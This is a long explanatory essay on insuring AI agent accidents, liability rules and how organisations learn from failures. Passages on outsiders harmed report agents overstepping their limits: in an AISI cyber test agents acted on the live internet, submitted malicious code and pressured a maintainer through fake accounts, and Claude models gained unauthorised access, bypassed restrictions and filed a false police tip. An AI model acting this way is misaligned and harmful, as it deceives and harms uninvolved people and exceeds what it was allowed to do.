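### When cover makes people careless

Insurance also weakens the reason to take care. If an insurer covers the whole loss and charges everyone $240, a customer gains nothing financially by spending $30 on a backup. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making customers pay the first part of any loss and refusing claims from customers who broke the policy's terms.

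In a December 2025 article, Trout proposes that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than customers cause by taking less care once insured. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 customers kept backups before they had insurance, so expected losses were $80,000. The insurer offers its discount but relies on a questionnaire, and 500 customers claim the discount without a working backup. Expected losses rise to $100,000 despite the insurer's effort. If the insurer instead checks the backups properly and every customer keeps a working one, expected losses fall to zero.

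Insurers therefore can't improve on a company that already takes sensible care. They can help most where companies have become careless, for example because they are rushing to win customers or have overconfident founders.

Trout concludes that insurers can add least to the prevention of small accidents that harm customers, because sellers already lose business when their products harm buyers, and because inspecting a small firm takes a lot of work relative to its premium. Insurers give far more attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million. Studies of pollution fit this pattern. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to have increased harm or reduced it only slightly, while insurance against oil spills and leaking waste tanks seems to have reduced it.

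The argument about lost business is weaker for agents than for many products, because buyers can't easily judge an agent's safety. Trout says insurers can help by certifying products, since they lose money if they certify a bad one. But the argument about cost applies fully. If a firm pays a few hundred dollars for cover, its insurer will send a questionnaire rather than an engineer.

Trout works for a company that insures AI agents. This makes his conclusion about small accidents more credible, because the conclusion limits the benefits he can claim for much of the business such a company could take on.

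### Who keeps the benefit of prevention

Trout's article also sets out the wider dispute over regulation by insurance. Its best-known supporters, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, compare insurers to regulators, who set standards and monitor behavior, and to courts, which work out who caused a harm. They give several reasons why an insurer would want fewer accidents. Any loss it prevents after selling a policy is profit. Safer customers let it charge less and win business from rivals, and a customer's willingness to take precautions helps it identify lower-risk customers.

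Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more skeptical. (Schwarcz also worked on the study of lawyers who discourage written breach reports.) They point out that after an insurer spends money making a customer safer, a competitor that paid nothing can benefit by offering that customer a lower premium the next year. Insurers may also find it cheaper to reduce liability than harm, for example by helping customers hide damaging information or meet requirements only superficially.

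Even the skeptics accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, and that specialized insurers can be good at it. Most of the successes involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. A mutual passes the savings from prevention on to its customers, so it has less reason to fear losing them to a rival.

The market for agent insurance looks more like the one the skeptics describe. Several insurers are competing to enter it with small policies, and each has a reason to keep its claims data private. Trout and colleagues blame this kind of competition for many of cyber insurance's problems and urge insurers to share data on agents from the start. Their plan for everyday agent losses is more hopeful than Trout's earlier article, but it depends on cooperation that they say will not happen by default.

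### What policies cover in 2026

Most insurance for agent accidents comes from policies that never mention AI. A cyber or professional liability policy may cover an agent's mistake because nobody thought to exclude it. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026 came from such "silent" coverage.

Silent cover provides almost none of the benefits described above. An insurer that doesn't ask about agents can't charge careless users more, and it may record a deleted database as an ordinary computer failure. Nearly half of the underwriters in one survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, although few businesses report a mature system for governing agents.

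Insurers have started to remove cover for harm caused by generative AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, the part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, which most businesses buy to cover claims from outsiders. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. The exclusion defines generative AI to include any trained system that can create text or code, so it applies to most agents.

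Insurers do not have to use the form. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and by July 2026 American regulators had approved more than 80% of such filings. Approval lets insurers use the exclusions, but the approval rate does not measure how many customers have one in their policy.

The new form matters more for severe accidents than for minor ones. General liability policies often don't cover lost data, so a firm in PocketOS's position may not lose much coverage because of the form. But a company whose agent injures a stranger could lose coverage under the main policy that would have paid the victim.

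Exclusions are spreading to other policies. Some insurers have added what Fenwick calls "absolute" AI exclusions to policies that protect directors or cover employment claims. Cyber policies have changed least, but they mainly cover break-ins and data theft, and no intruder is involved when an agent deletes data with a valid password. Because each insurer narrows its policy separately, a company can hold four policies, none of which covers an agent's accident, and may not find out until it makes a claim.

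An exclusion has mixed effects on safety. It ends moral hazard, since the customer bears the loss again. But it also means that no insurer records the loss, studies it or rewards the customer for preventing another.

A few insurers now sell policies specifically for AI failures, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues call these policies expensive, scarce and often narrow, and Fenwick says few companies have adopted them. Older kinds of insurance give a rough guide to prices. Premiums typically run from 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit for cyber insurance, and from 0.3% to 3% for technology companies' professional liability insurance. At those rates, $50 million of cover would cost between $25,000 and $1.5 million a year. Agent policies probably cost more for the same protection, because insurers charge extra for risks they don't understand.

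There seems to be no public example yet of an agent insurance policy changing a customer's practice. Trout and colleagues would have had good reason to describe one, but their success stories come from other industries. The closest is AIUC-1, a safety standard for agents that Trout's employer publishes and revises every quarter. Companies must pass outside tests of their agents to be certified, and some may well have tightened their safeguards to pass. Showing that insurance reduced their losses would require comparing them with the losses of similar companies that had no such policy.

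### Pricing an agent that keeps changing

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies, waiting for claims and adjusting their prices. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for agents. They say that the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months, and that lessons from claims can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. By then, customers may be giving agents tasks eight times as long. A customer can also switch models or give an agent new permissions the day after the policy starts.

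An insurer relying on old claims could expect too many accidents and still underestimate the worst ones. Trout and colleagues built an index of recorded AI incidents, which roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, and an index of usage, which grew about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years. They warn that the data are noisy and mix very different problems, including deliberate misuse, so the index is weak evidence about agent accidents. Meanwhile, the largest claims have grown from an airline's invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths and lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

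Their alternative is to test the agent the customer uses. Ordinary trials would estimate how often it fails, and deliberate attempts to break it would show how badly it can fail. The insurer would multiply the chance of failure per job by the cost of a failure and the number of jobs, then adjust for safeguards and profit. For example, if an agent does 20,000 jobs a year and fails once in 100,000 jobs, at a cost of $50,000 per failure, the expected annual loss is $10,000.

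Low failure rates are hard to measure. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 test jobs without a failure, and the insurer would have to repeat the tests after major changes to the agent. Testing can therefore distinguish an unreliable agent from a reasonably reliable one, but it is much less useful for pricing rare disasters.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose using an agent's log to price insurance for each task. Their method sorts the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing and deleting, and scores each one mainly on whether anyone could undo it. It then combines the scores with the value of what the agent could damage and the terms of the policy to set the premium. An agent that only reads files would add almost nothing to the premium, but giving it access to a bank's payment system might add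 a great deal.

In a simulation, charging one price for the whole product gave an average pricing error of $17,700 per task, and this method cut it to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers paid far too much and left, so the remaining customers were riskier and the price rose again. But the method's accuracy comes partly from the simulation's design, because similar rules produced both the simulated losses and the prices. A harder test used 5,000 logs from real coding agents. The score ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

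More accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses in the study, since a premium only determines who pays for them. Those losses fell when the system used the same information to stop or review dangerous actions before the agent carried them out. On 1,000 coding logs, this cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. It required reviewing 18.8% of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers had to review 51.3% for the same protection. The dollar amounts are estimates based on public incidents, because no insurer yet has a history of settled agent claims.

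Xu and colleagues also argue that insurers can price cover only for agents with a defined job and limited permissions, because otherwise there are no comparable records. If insurers insisted on this, a company that wanted cover would have to limit its agent's permissions, which is one of the precautions Crane called for after the PocketOS deletion.

### One model and thousands of claims

Insurance works best when customers' accidents are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $100,000. The insurer expects ten claims a year, worth $1 million in total. If the accidents are independent, it will get more than 20 claims less than once every 500 years, so a few million dollars in reserve is plenty. Now suppose every company uses the same model and all the risk comes from one hidden defect. The average loss is still $1 million a year, but the insurer now has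 a 1% chance each year of having to pay $100 million at once, and that sum grows as it signs up more customers.

Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. Three developers supply the models behind most business use, and one update can change how agents behave for all of a developer's customers at once. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made a popular model flatter its users, and withdrew it about a week later. An update that made a model slightly more likely to delete things could damage many companies before anyone connected the accidents.

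Trout and colleagues note that developers offer several models with different weaknesses, and that most companies building on them keep a second supplier ready. These alternatives help if a model goes offline, but not if a working model deletes the wrong storage volume.

For now, insurers protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend such exclusions until insurers can estimate the risk better. The exclusions are sensible for an insurer, but they remove the claims from which people could learn the most about models. They can also lead to disputes over what caused a loss. The PocketOS deletion had several causes, and without detailed logs an insurer and its customer could not settle whether the model was the main one.

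One advantage of shared models is that an insurer with many customers on the same model could notice a new fault after a handful of claims, and a single fix by the developer would protect everyone using the model. But the insurer receives those claims only if it covers the fault, and it needs some influence over the developer, which is usually not its customer, to get the fault fixed.

### A compulsory mutual for disasters

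Trout wants governments to require the few companies building the most advanced models to buy their own insurance against specific catastrophes, with coverage limits of perhaps $2 billion or more. The policies could not exclude the dangers insurers most want to avoid, such as critical infrastructure failures. Developers could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have little reason to challenge its owner.

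He contrasts this with requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of AI harm. Insurers would then spread their attention over thousands of small risks, wait for claims and exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest developers would insure themselves, and little would change.

Ordinary insurers probably would not sell the cover Trout proposes. From his conversations with them, he expects a few to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, and hardly any to go much beyond $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly if they don't. Members of a mutual would help pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected. The mutual could also borrow engineers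 from its members, who have most of the relevant expertise.

It is unclear whether anyone could set the premium. Insurers have sometimes done well with little data. In the 1970s, they estimated that a serious nuclear accident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had put the rate at once in 20,000 years. But the September 11 attacks and the COVID lockdowns caught insurers unprepared because they had not considered such events seriously enough to price them. A mutual with few members would also spread risk poorly, so most of its value would have to come from inspections and safety conditions.

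Trout also acknowledges that where courts judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, a single insurer for the whole industry may prefer to keep standards low, because higher standards would make its members easier to sue. He prefers strict liability, which removes that incentive.

Under the proposal, developers would pay in advance for the risk of a disaster, even if no customer had ever complained about a deleted file, so their incentive to be careful wouldn't depend on small losses. But the mutual would need evidence about a disaster that hadn't happened yet, and minor failures would be some of the best available. With billions of dollars at stake, it would have a much stronger reason than any insurer covering lost databases to work out which failures were warnings of a disaster.

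## Harm to outsiders and losses larger than the company

The proposal for compulsory disaster insurance builds on a matrix in which Trout sorts accidents by who gets hurt and by how large and how frequent the losses are, counting an accident as large if it costs more than $100 million. With examples involving agents, his matrix looks like this:

| | Harm to customers | Harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|
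| **Small, frequent losses** | An agent deletes its user's database | An agent submits a false report to a stranger's website |
| **Large, rare losses** | A coding agent adds a bug to a platform that thousands of companies depend on | An agent running a chemical plant causes a leak that kills people in the next town |

Market pressure is strongest when losses are small, frequent and borne by customers. But Replit grew after its agent deleted a database, which suggests that even this pressure is weak for agents. Third parties have even less power, because they don't buy the product and so can't stop buying it. In the economic models that Trout reviews, liability therefore matters more when a company harms outsiders, as a polluter does, than when it harms customers.

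Preventing a rare disaster wins a company little business. People also tend to treat very small probabilities as zero, and managers often leave a job after a few years, long before their caution could bring any benefit. The market does least to prevent an accident like the chemical leak, which is rare and also harms third parties, who are in a weak position.

Trout leaves frequent disasters out of the matrix. He expects investment in the industry would slow sharply if AI caused them and engineers couldn't quickly find a fix.

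One accident can also hurt both customers and outsiders. The PocketOS deletion harmed a customer and the rental firms that relied on it, and an agent that checked before deleting would have protected them all. Companies have the least market incentive to add precautions that protect only outsiders, especially if those precautions make the agent less useful.

### What agents have done to strangers

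In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing AI agents when some of them acted against people who had nothing to do with the test. The agents' task was to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unapproved actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Claude Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides what goes into the software. The maintainer refused the code.

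AISI had made this easier by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off filters that block misuse. In some runs, a configuration error also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task as intended. But agents also broke out of the task's limits in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not tell to what extent the agents believed that the people they targeted were fictional.

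Later experiments make innocent confusion a less convincing explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the task in a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The agent deceived people in order to finish an assigned task, which makes the incident relevant to accidents caused by recklessness.

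AISI found no lasting harm to anyone, so the main loss was time. The maintainer had to examine the code and resist the pressure. GitHub, which hosts the project, helped clean up what the agents left behind. British taxpayers paid AISI's costs. A maintainer who has lost only a few hours usually has little to sue for.

It was also a near miss. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached anyone who installed the software. An outsider whom nobody had asked to take part prevented this by paying attention. AISI judged that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

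AISI responded by tightening its controls on internet access, adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a test, and checking that its tasks can be solved as intended. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) argued that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Most companies have drawn narrower lessons from an agent deleting a database. But AISI exists to find such behavior and has no sales to protect, so its response is weak evidence of what a company would do.

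Outsiders may not know that an agent has harmed them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of tests. It did not find the fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. The two recurring problems Anthropic named were recklessness, which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task," and a tendency to disregard evidence that the internet was real.

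Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, covers less serious cases. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). They then found it marked as spam and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

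Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had minimal impact. A company has an interest in reaching that conclusion about its own accidents, but the police's account of the Philadelphia case supports it. If the tip had been more convincing, detectives might have spent days on it, and a victim's family might have had false hope.

A failure that does its victims almost no harm can still lead a developer to take precautions. In this case, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It also began changing its training to make such behavior less likely, notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

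The circumstances were unusually favorable, though. Anthropic was the developer, deployer and user, so it had the records and could fix the problem itself. Some of the victims were government agencies, and regulators were already asking about agents. But if a customer's agent submits a false form to a small shop's website, the shop owner will probably delete the form without knowing where it came from.

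### Volunteers who check AI-written bug reports

Open-source maintainers are harmed more regularly. Many projects ask the public to report security flaws, and some pay for good reports. People now submit AI-written reports that look plausible but describe flaws that don't exist. Maintainers can't ignore these reports, because a real flaw might put millions of users at risk.

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. He wrote on his blog in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were worthless AI output, and that only about 5% of all reports had described a real vulnerability. Three or four people read each report, and each might spend half an hour to three hours on it, so one worthless report could take 1.5 to 12 hours of work, much of it by volunteers.

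If a report takes five minutes to produce with AI and has a 1 in 20 chance of earning $500, the sender earns an average of $25 for those five minutes. The sender has no financial reason to check the report first, because the maintainers will do that for free. Economists call this kind of burden an externality, because it falls on people who have no say in the activity that causes it and are not paid for bearing it.

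In January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports, which removed one reason to send bad ones but also ended payments to honest researchers. The maintainers and researchers therefore bore the burden of both the bad reports and the fix, while the companies that sold the AI tools paid nothing toward either.

Most of these reports probably come from people using chatbots, so they aren't strictly agent accidents. AI can also help maintainers, as it did in autumn 2025, when a researcher using AI tools sent curl a list of possible bugs that led to about 50 fixes. A sender who had to pay for the maintainers' time would have reason to send lists like that one and discard the rest. The burden also matters for accidents, because AISI's test depended on a maintainer taking the time to look closely at suspicious code, and false reports leave maintainers less time to do that.

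### When the loss is larger than the company

A court may order a company to pay for harm it does to outsiders, but the company can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Such a company has too little reason to prevent that harm.

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets, and each year its agents have a 0.1% chance of causing an accident that does $500 billion of damage. A precaution that costs $30 million a year would halve that chance. The expected loss to society is $500 million a year, so the precaution saves $250 million a year, more than eight times what it costs. But the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million a year and the precaution saves it $10 million. Taking the precaution would therefore leave the developer $20 million a year worse off, even though society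 as a whole would gain $220 million a year.

A developer that cared only about money would take the precaution if it had more than $60 billion at stake. With less at stake, it would skip the precaution even under the strictest liability rule, because it couldn't pay the full damages.

The developer also has no financial reason to limit the size of a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. A measure that reduced the damage from $500 billion to $100 billion would save society $400 million a year on average, but it would save the developer nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it.

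Economists have found one effect that works the other way. After an accident, victims can't collect money that the company has already spent on safety, so in a sense they share the cost of the precaution. This hardly matters for rare disasters. In the example, it reduces the company's real cost for the $30 million precaution by only $15,000.

A developer would never have to pay for some losses, even if it had the money. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown, especially if insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. Courts would probably not make the developer pay for most of that, since they limit claims for purely financial losses. The developer might also expect help from the government, because the government can't credibly promise to let an essential industry fail.

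There is good evidence that companies respond to these incentives. Trout cites pollution studies that found strong signs of the judgment-proof effect. In one, the economist Judson Boomhower examined oil and gas producers in Texas after the state required them to have financial cover for environmental damage. Many of the smallest producers left the industry, and environmental results improved.

Small deployers probably resemble those producers more than the leading AI developers do. A contractor with $2 million in assets might use an agent to run equipment at water treatment plants. If the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, a $20,000 safeguard that halves the chance would save society an average of $250,000 a year, but would save the contractor only $10,000, because it can lose no more than its assets. The contractor would be judgment-proof for an accident ten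 thousand times smaller than the developer's.

### Why rich developers may still neglect disasters

Trout concluded that judgment-proofness was not the main reason why AI developers would take too little care, though he had expected it to be and had argued so before with the law professor Gabriel Weil. He asked whether developers could survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, because each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets. Smaller startups plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because their survival would depend largely on whether investors gave them more money after a disaster. These figures are from 2025, and leading developers have grown much larger since then.

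The $20 billion figure makes sense for a study of insurance, but a catastrophe could cost far more, and even very large companies may be unable to pay for a $500 billion loss in full. Trout's finding therefore doesn't rule out judgment-proofness as a problem for the worst accidents.

But Trout has another argument that doesn't depend on the amount. The simple model assumes that owners can lose only a company's current assets, when they can also lose its future profits. A developer that investors value at $300 billion because they expect huge profits has much more to lose than its cash. If its owners stood to lose the full $300 billion, the precaution in the example would save them $150 million a year, so they would pay $30 million for it. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act very differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case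 of an accident.

He thinks the race for market share explains more. In 2024, OpenAI spent considerably more on research and development than it received in revenue. Developers' leaders often say the race to build human-level AI could decide humanity's future, and people who believe this will not readily slow down to avoid a small risk of a lawsuit. Larger models are also reliably more capable, so spending on them is a surer way to get ahead than spending on preventing disasters.

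Competition can make even a very rich company behave as if it were judgment-proof. Suppose the $30 million precaution in the earlier example also delays a product, and the developer loses $1 billion in sales to its competitors during the delay. The developer would now need more than $2 trillion at stake for the precaution to be worthwhile. Most of that $1 billion isn't a loss to society, because customers buy from someone else instead.

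Fear of bankruptcy can make this worse. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric modeled companies that might go bankrupt because of an accident or poor profits. Companies that mainly feared an accident sometimes took more care than was worthwhile. Those that mainly feared poor profits took even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts. A startup that is losing billions of dollars and needs to keep impressing its investors is more likely to mainly fear poor profits.

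A company in a race also has less reason to fund research on disasters because its competitors can use the results. Suppose a $100 million project would save each of five developers $40 million in expected losses. Together they would save $200 million, but none of them would pay for the project alone.

Trout's evidence that developers neglect this research is suggestive but not strong. He cites press reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after releasing a model, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer said it should have "much more" priority when the survey's examples of safety research included biased AI. Trout infers that research on catastrophes is especially neglected,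 but the survey measured what researchers wanted, not what companies spent. More recent evidence weakens his claim, because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was delaying the training of its next model to improve safety.

Individuals can face the same temptation as companies. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone deciding whether to call off a project that has a 1% chance of being the one that threatens humanity. This person values humanity's future less than ten times as much as their own career. By their own values, the expected loss from going ahead is less than a tenth of a career, while calling off the project would seriously damage their career. If they also believe that a competitor will go ahead anyway, the expected loss seems smaller still. The example concerns AI systems with bad goals, but the same reasoning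 applies to a reckless agent with access to something dangerous.

### Charging for the disaster in advance

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes a way to make developers pay for disasters whose damages they could never afford. When an AI system causes a small accident that reveals a risk of a much larger one, the proposal would let courts award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss. These damages would reflect the part of the larger risk that insurers could not cover and for which courts could not collect compensation after a disaster.

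In the earlier example, the agents of the developer with $20 billion create an expected loss of $500 million a year, but the developer would pay only $20 million of that, which leaves $480 million. If the same flaw also led to 100 successful lawsuits a year over small accidents, each for $200,000, courts could add $4.8 million to each award under Weil's proposal. If the $30 million precaution halved the number of small accidents along with the risk of disaster, it would save the developer $240 million a year in punitive damages. With the $10 million it already saved, the developer's benefit would be $250 million, the same as society's.

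This proposal would do more than any other to make minor failures useful. Developers would pay smaller amounts that they can afford before a disaster, instead of facing a single bill afterward that is too large to pay. They would also have a reason to look for the minor failures that are most informative about major ones, because those would be the most expensive.

The numbers would be very hard to prove, because a court would have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance were 0.01% and the court accepted 0.1%, the developer would pay about ten times too much. The court would also have to decide whether the small accident and the disaster would have the same cause. A lawyer could argue that an agent that guessed before deleting a database might also guess before opening a valve, and the developer would reply that it would never let this agent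 control a valve. Supporters can fairly answer that a regulator deciding how much safety to require needs the same estimates, and that charging nothing for the risk is certainly wrong. But a regulator makes the estimate once, while juries would make it anew in each case and might reach very different figures.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only when a defendant acted with malice or consciously disregarded a danger, and an agent can be reckless without the company being reckless. Weil would drop that requirement. A legislature could do that, but the constitutional limits are harder to avoid. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and in the example they are 24 times as large. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury can't punish a defendant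 for harming people who are not part of the case. An earlier case, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), gives Weil's proposal some support. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did.

Even if courts accepted the idea, many useful cases would never reach them. Customers' contracts often limit what they can claim, and a developer facing an extra $4.8 million would have good reason to settle privately. The settlement would still cost the developer money, but nobody else would learn from the accident. Near misses wouldn't reach court either, because a person who hasn't been harmed has no reason to sue. In AISI's test, for example, the maintainer who rejected the malicious code prevented the injury that a lawsuit would have required.

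## How organizations learn from failures and how they come to accept them

After paying for an accident, a company still has to work out what went wrong and change what it does. Researchers have measured how often this happens in industries that keep good accident records. Others have studied how people come to accept a fault after seeing it repeatedly without a disaster.

### Airlines, railroads and rockets

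Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 American airlines that had a total of 1,346 accidents and incidents from 1983 to 1997. An accident killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged a plane, while an incident only put safety at risk. They counted each airline's events over the previous three years, giving recent ones more weight, and tested whether airlines with more past events had fewer later ones, controlling for size, age and profit.

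For airlines, one extra event in the previous year predicted only about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or 1% of the average rate. The variety of causes mattered much more. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes behind an airline's past events predicted 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, or about 40% of the average. Once Haunschild and Sullivan took this variety into account, the number of past events no longer had a statistically significant effect.

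An airline executive gave an example of why having varied failures might help an organization learn. One of the airline's pilots took off without removing ice from the plane, which caused an accident. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. Because the two accidents looked so different, the airline searched for something they had in common instead of blaming the pilot for one and the mechanics for the other. It found that it had taught everyone to put on-time departures first.

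The airlines learned much less from repeating a mistake. Having had more events with a particular cause did not reduce later events with that cause, unless it had been the only cause of the earlier ones. This is discouraging for agents, because an accident like the PocketOS deletion has several causes. A developer may learn less from a hundred deleted databases than from ten failures of different kinds. An agent that deletes a folder and an agent that sends the police a false tip both acted without checking, though the two failures don't seem to have much else in common. A developer is in a good position to notice that, unlike a customer who has had only one accident.

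The largest airlines were an exception. The variety of their own accidents did not affect their accident rates, but those rates fell as the whole industry flew more miles. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that the large airlines were learning from other airlines. The large airlines may also have benefited from better planes and stricter rules introduced over the same years.

Railroads provide clearer evidence about learning from others. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analyzed the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was far from the level it aimed for, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours*, studied the same industry and period and found that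 railroads learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own. They learned mostly through new regulations and through outside agencies that investigated accidents and recommended changes, and seldom by studying the other companies' accidents themselves. Dahlin and Baum conclude that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own."

No agency investigates AI agent accidents in this way. If agent companies are like railroads, they lack the part of the system that did the most to spread lessons from accidents.

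Rocket launches are a useful comparison because a failed launch is expensive and almost impossible to hide. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, of which about 9% failed. Organizations improved after their own failures and after those of other organizations. Madsen and Desai detected no improvement after successes, according to the passages quoted in Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate failure part 1* (2012).

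Summaries of Madsen and Desai's study make it sound more optimistic than it is. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organizations that had failed were less likely to fail in the future than organizations that never had. Madsen and Desai claim only that failure improves an organization's chances compared with its own earlier record. A launch company with ten failures may still be more dangerous than one with none. The same summary reports that, a year later, organizations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. The second figure means little if they had learned almost nothing from successes.

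### What small failures teach

Small failures can prevent catastrophic ones only if organizations learn from the small ones. Madsen and Desai found that space launch organizations learned more from larger failures, and little from small failures and near misses.

Other industries show a similar pattern. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) reviews research which found that accidents reduced later ones most when they were costly, hurt many people or got a lot of press. One of the studies found that railroads invested more in things like new track after heavily covered accidents. An organization would probably learn less from a lost folder, because it costs little, injures nobody and doesn't make the news.

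Haunschild and Sullivan found that a varied history of accidents led to fewer accidents, and a varied history of incidents led to fewer incidents. They did not test whether incidents led to fewer accidents, so their study can't settle whether small failures prevent large ones, which is the claim that optimists about AI agents need to support.

The best evidence on near misses comes from a later study of American airlines, *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016), which used data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from their own accidents and from other airlines' accidents. They also learned from near misses, but only when the danger was obvious. According to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, this meant that the near miss had to belong to a category that people recognized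 and knew had caused accidents before.

By that standard, companies should now be likely to learn from an agent that nearly deletes a live database, because such deletions are well known. They are much less likely to learn from an agent that finds a stray password and uses it harmlessly, even though that step made the PocketOS deletion possible. Airlines failed to learn from the near misses that would be most useful, those that show a kind of accident that hasn't happened yet.

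Near misses can be hard to interpret, even for careful observers. Georgetown University describes a month of monitoring at four American airports for aircraft that came within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground. This happened 5 times in 16,433 encounters at Memphis and 8 times in 148,883 at Kennedy Airport in New York, so the rate at Memphis was almost six times as high. Memphis may have been more dangerous, or its pilots and controllers may have been good at handling aircraft close together. With so few cases, chance may also explain much of the difference.

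Banks are an exception to the general pattern. Kim and Miner, cited by Dahlin and colleagues, found that banks learned more from other banks' near failures than from actual failures. Unlike a failed bank, one that nearly failed is still around to explain how it recovered. PocketOS also survived, so Crane could publish a detailed account and a list of remedies.

Organizations also forget what they learn from failures. University of Texas at Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) describes research by Pamela Haunschild and two colleagues, who found that organizations go through cycles of learning and forgetting. Dahlin and colleagues explain that people concentrate on safety after a failure, but profits and other goals eventually draw their attention away again. They warn that failure rates can return to their earlier level unless an organization builds the lesson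 into its equipment or routines. With AI agents, that could mean giving the agent a password that doesn't allow it to delete anything, because staff will probably forget a warning to watch it carefully.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, but cold weather had made them too stiff to do it.

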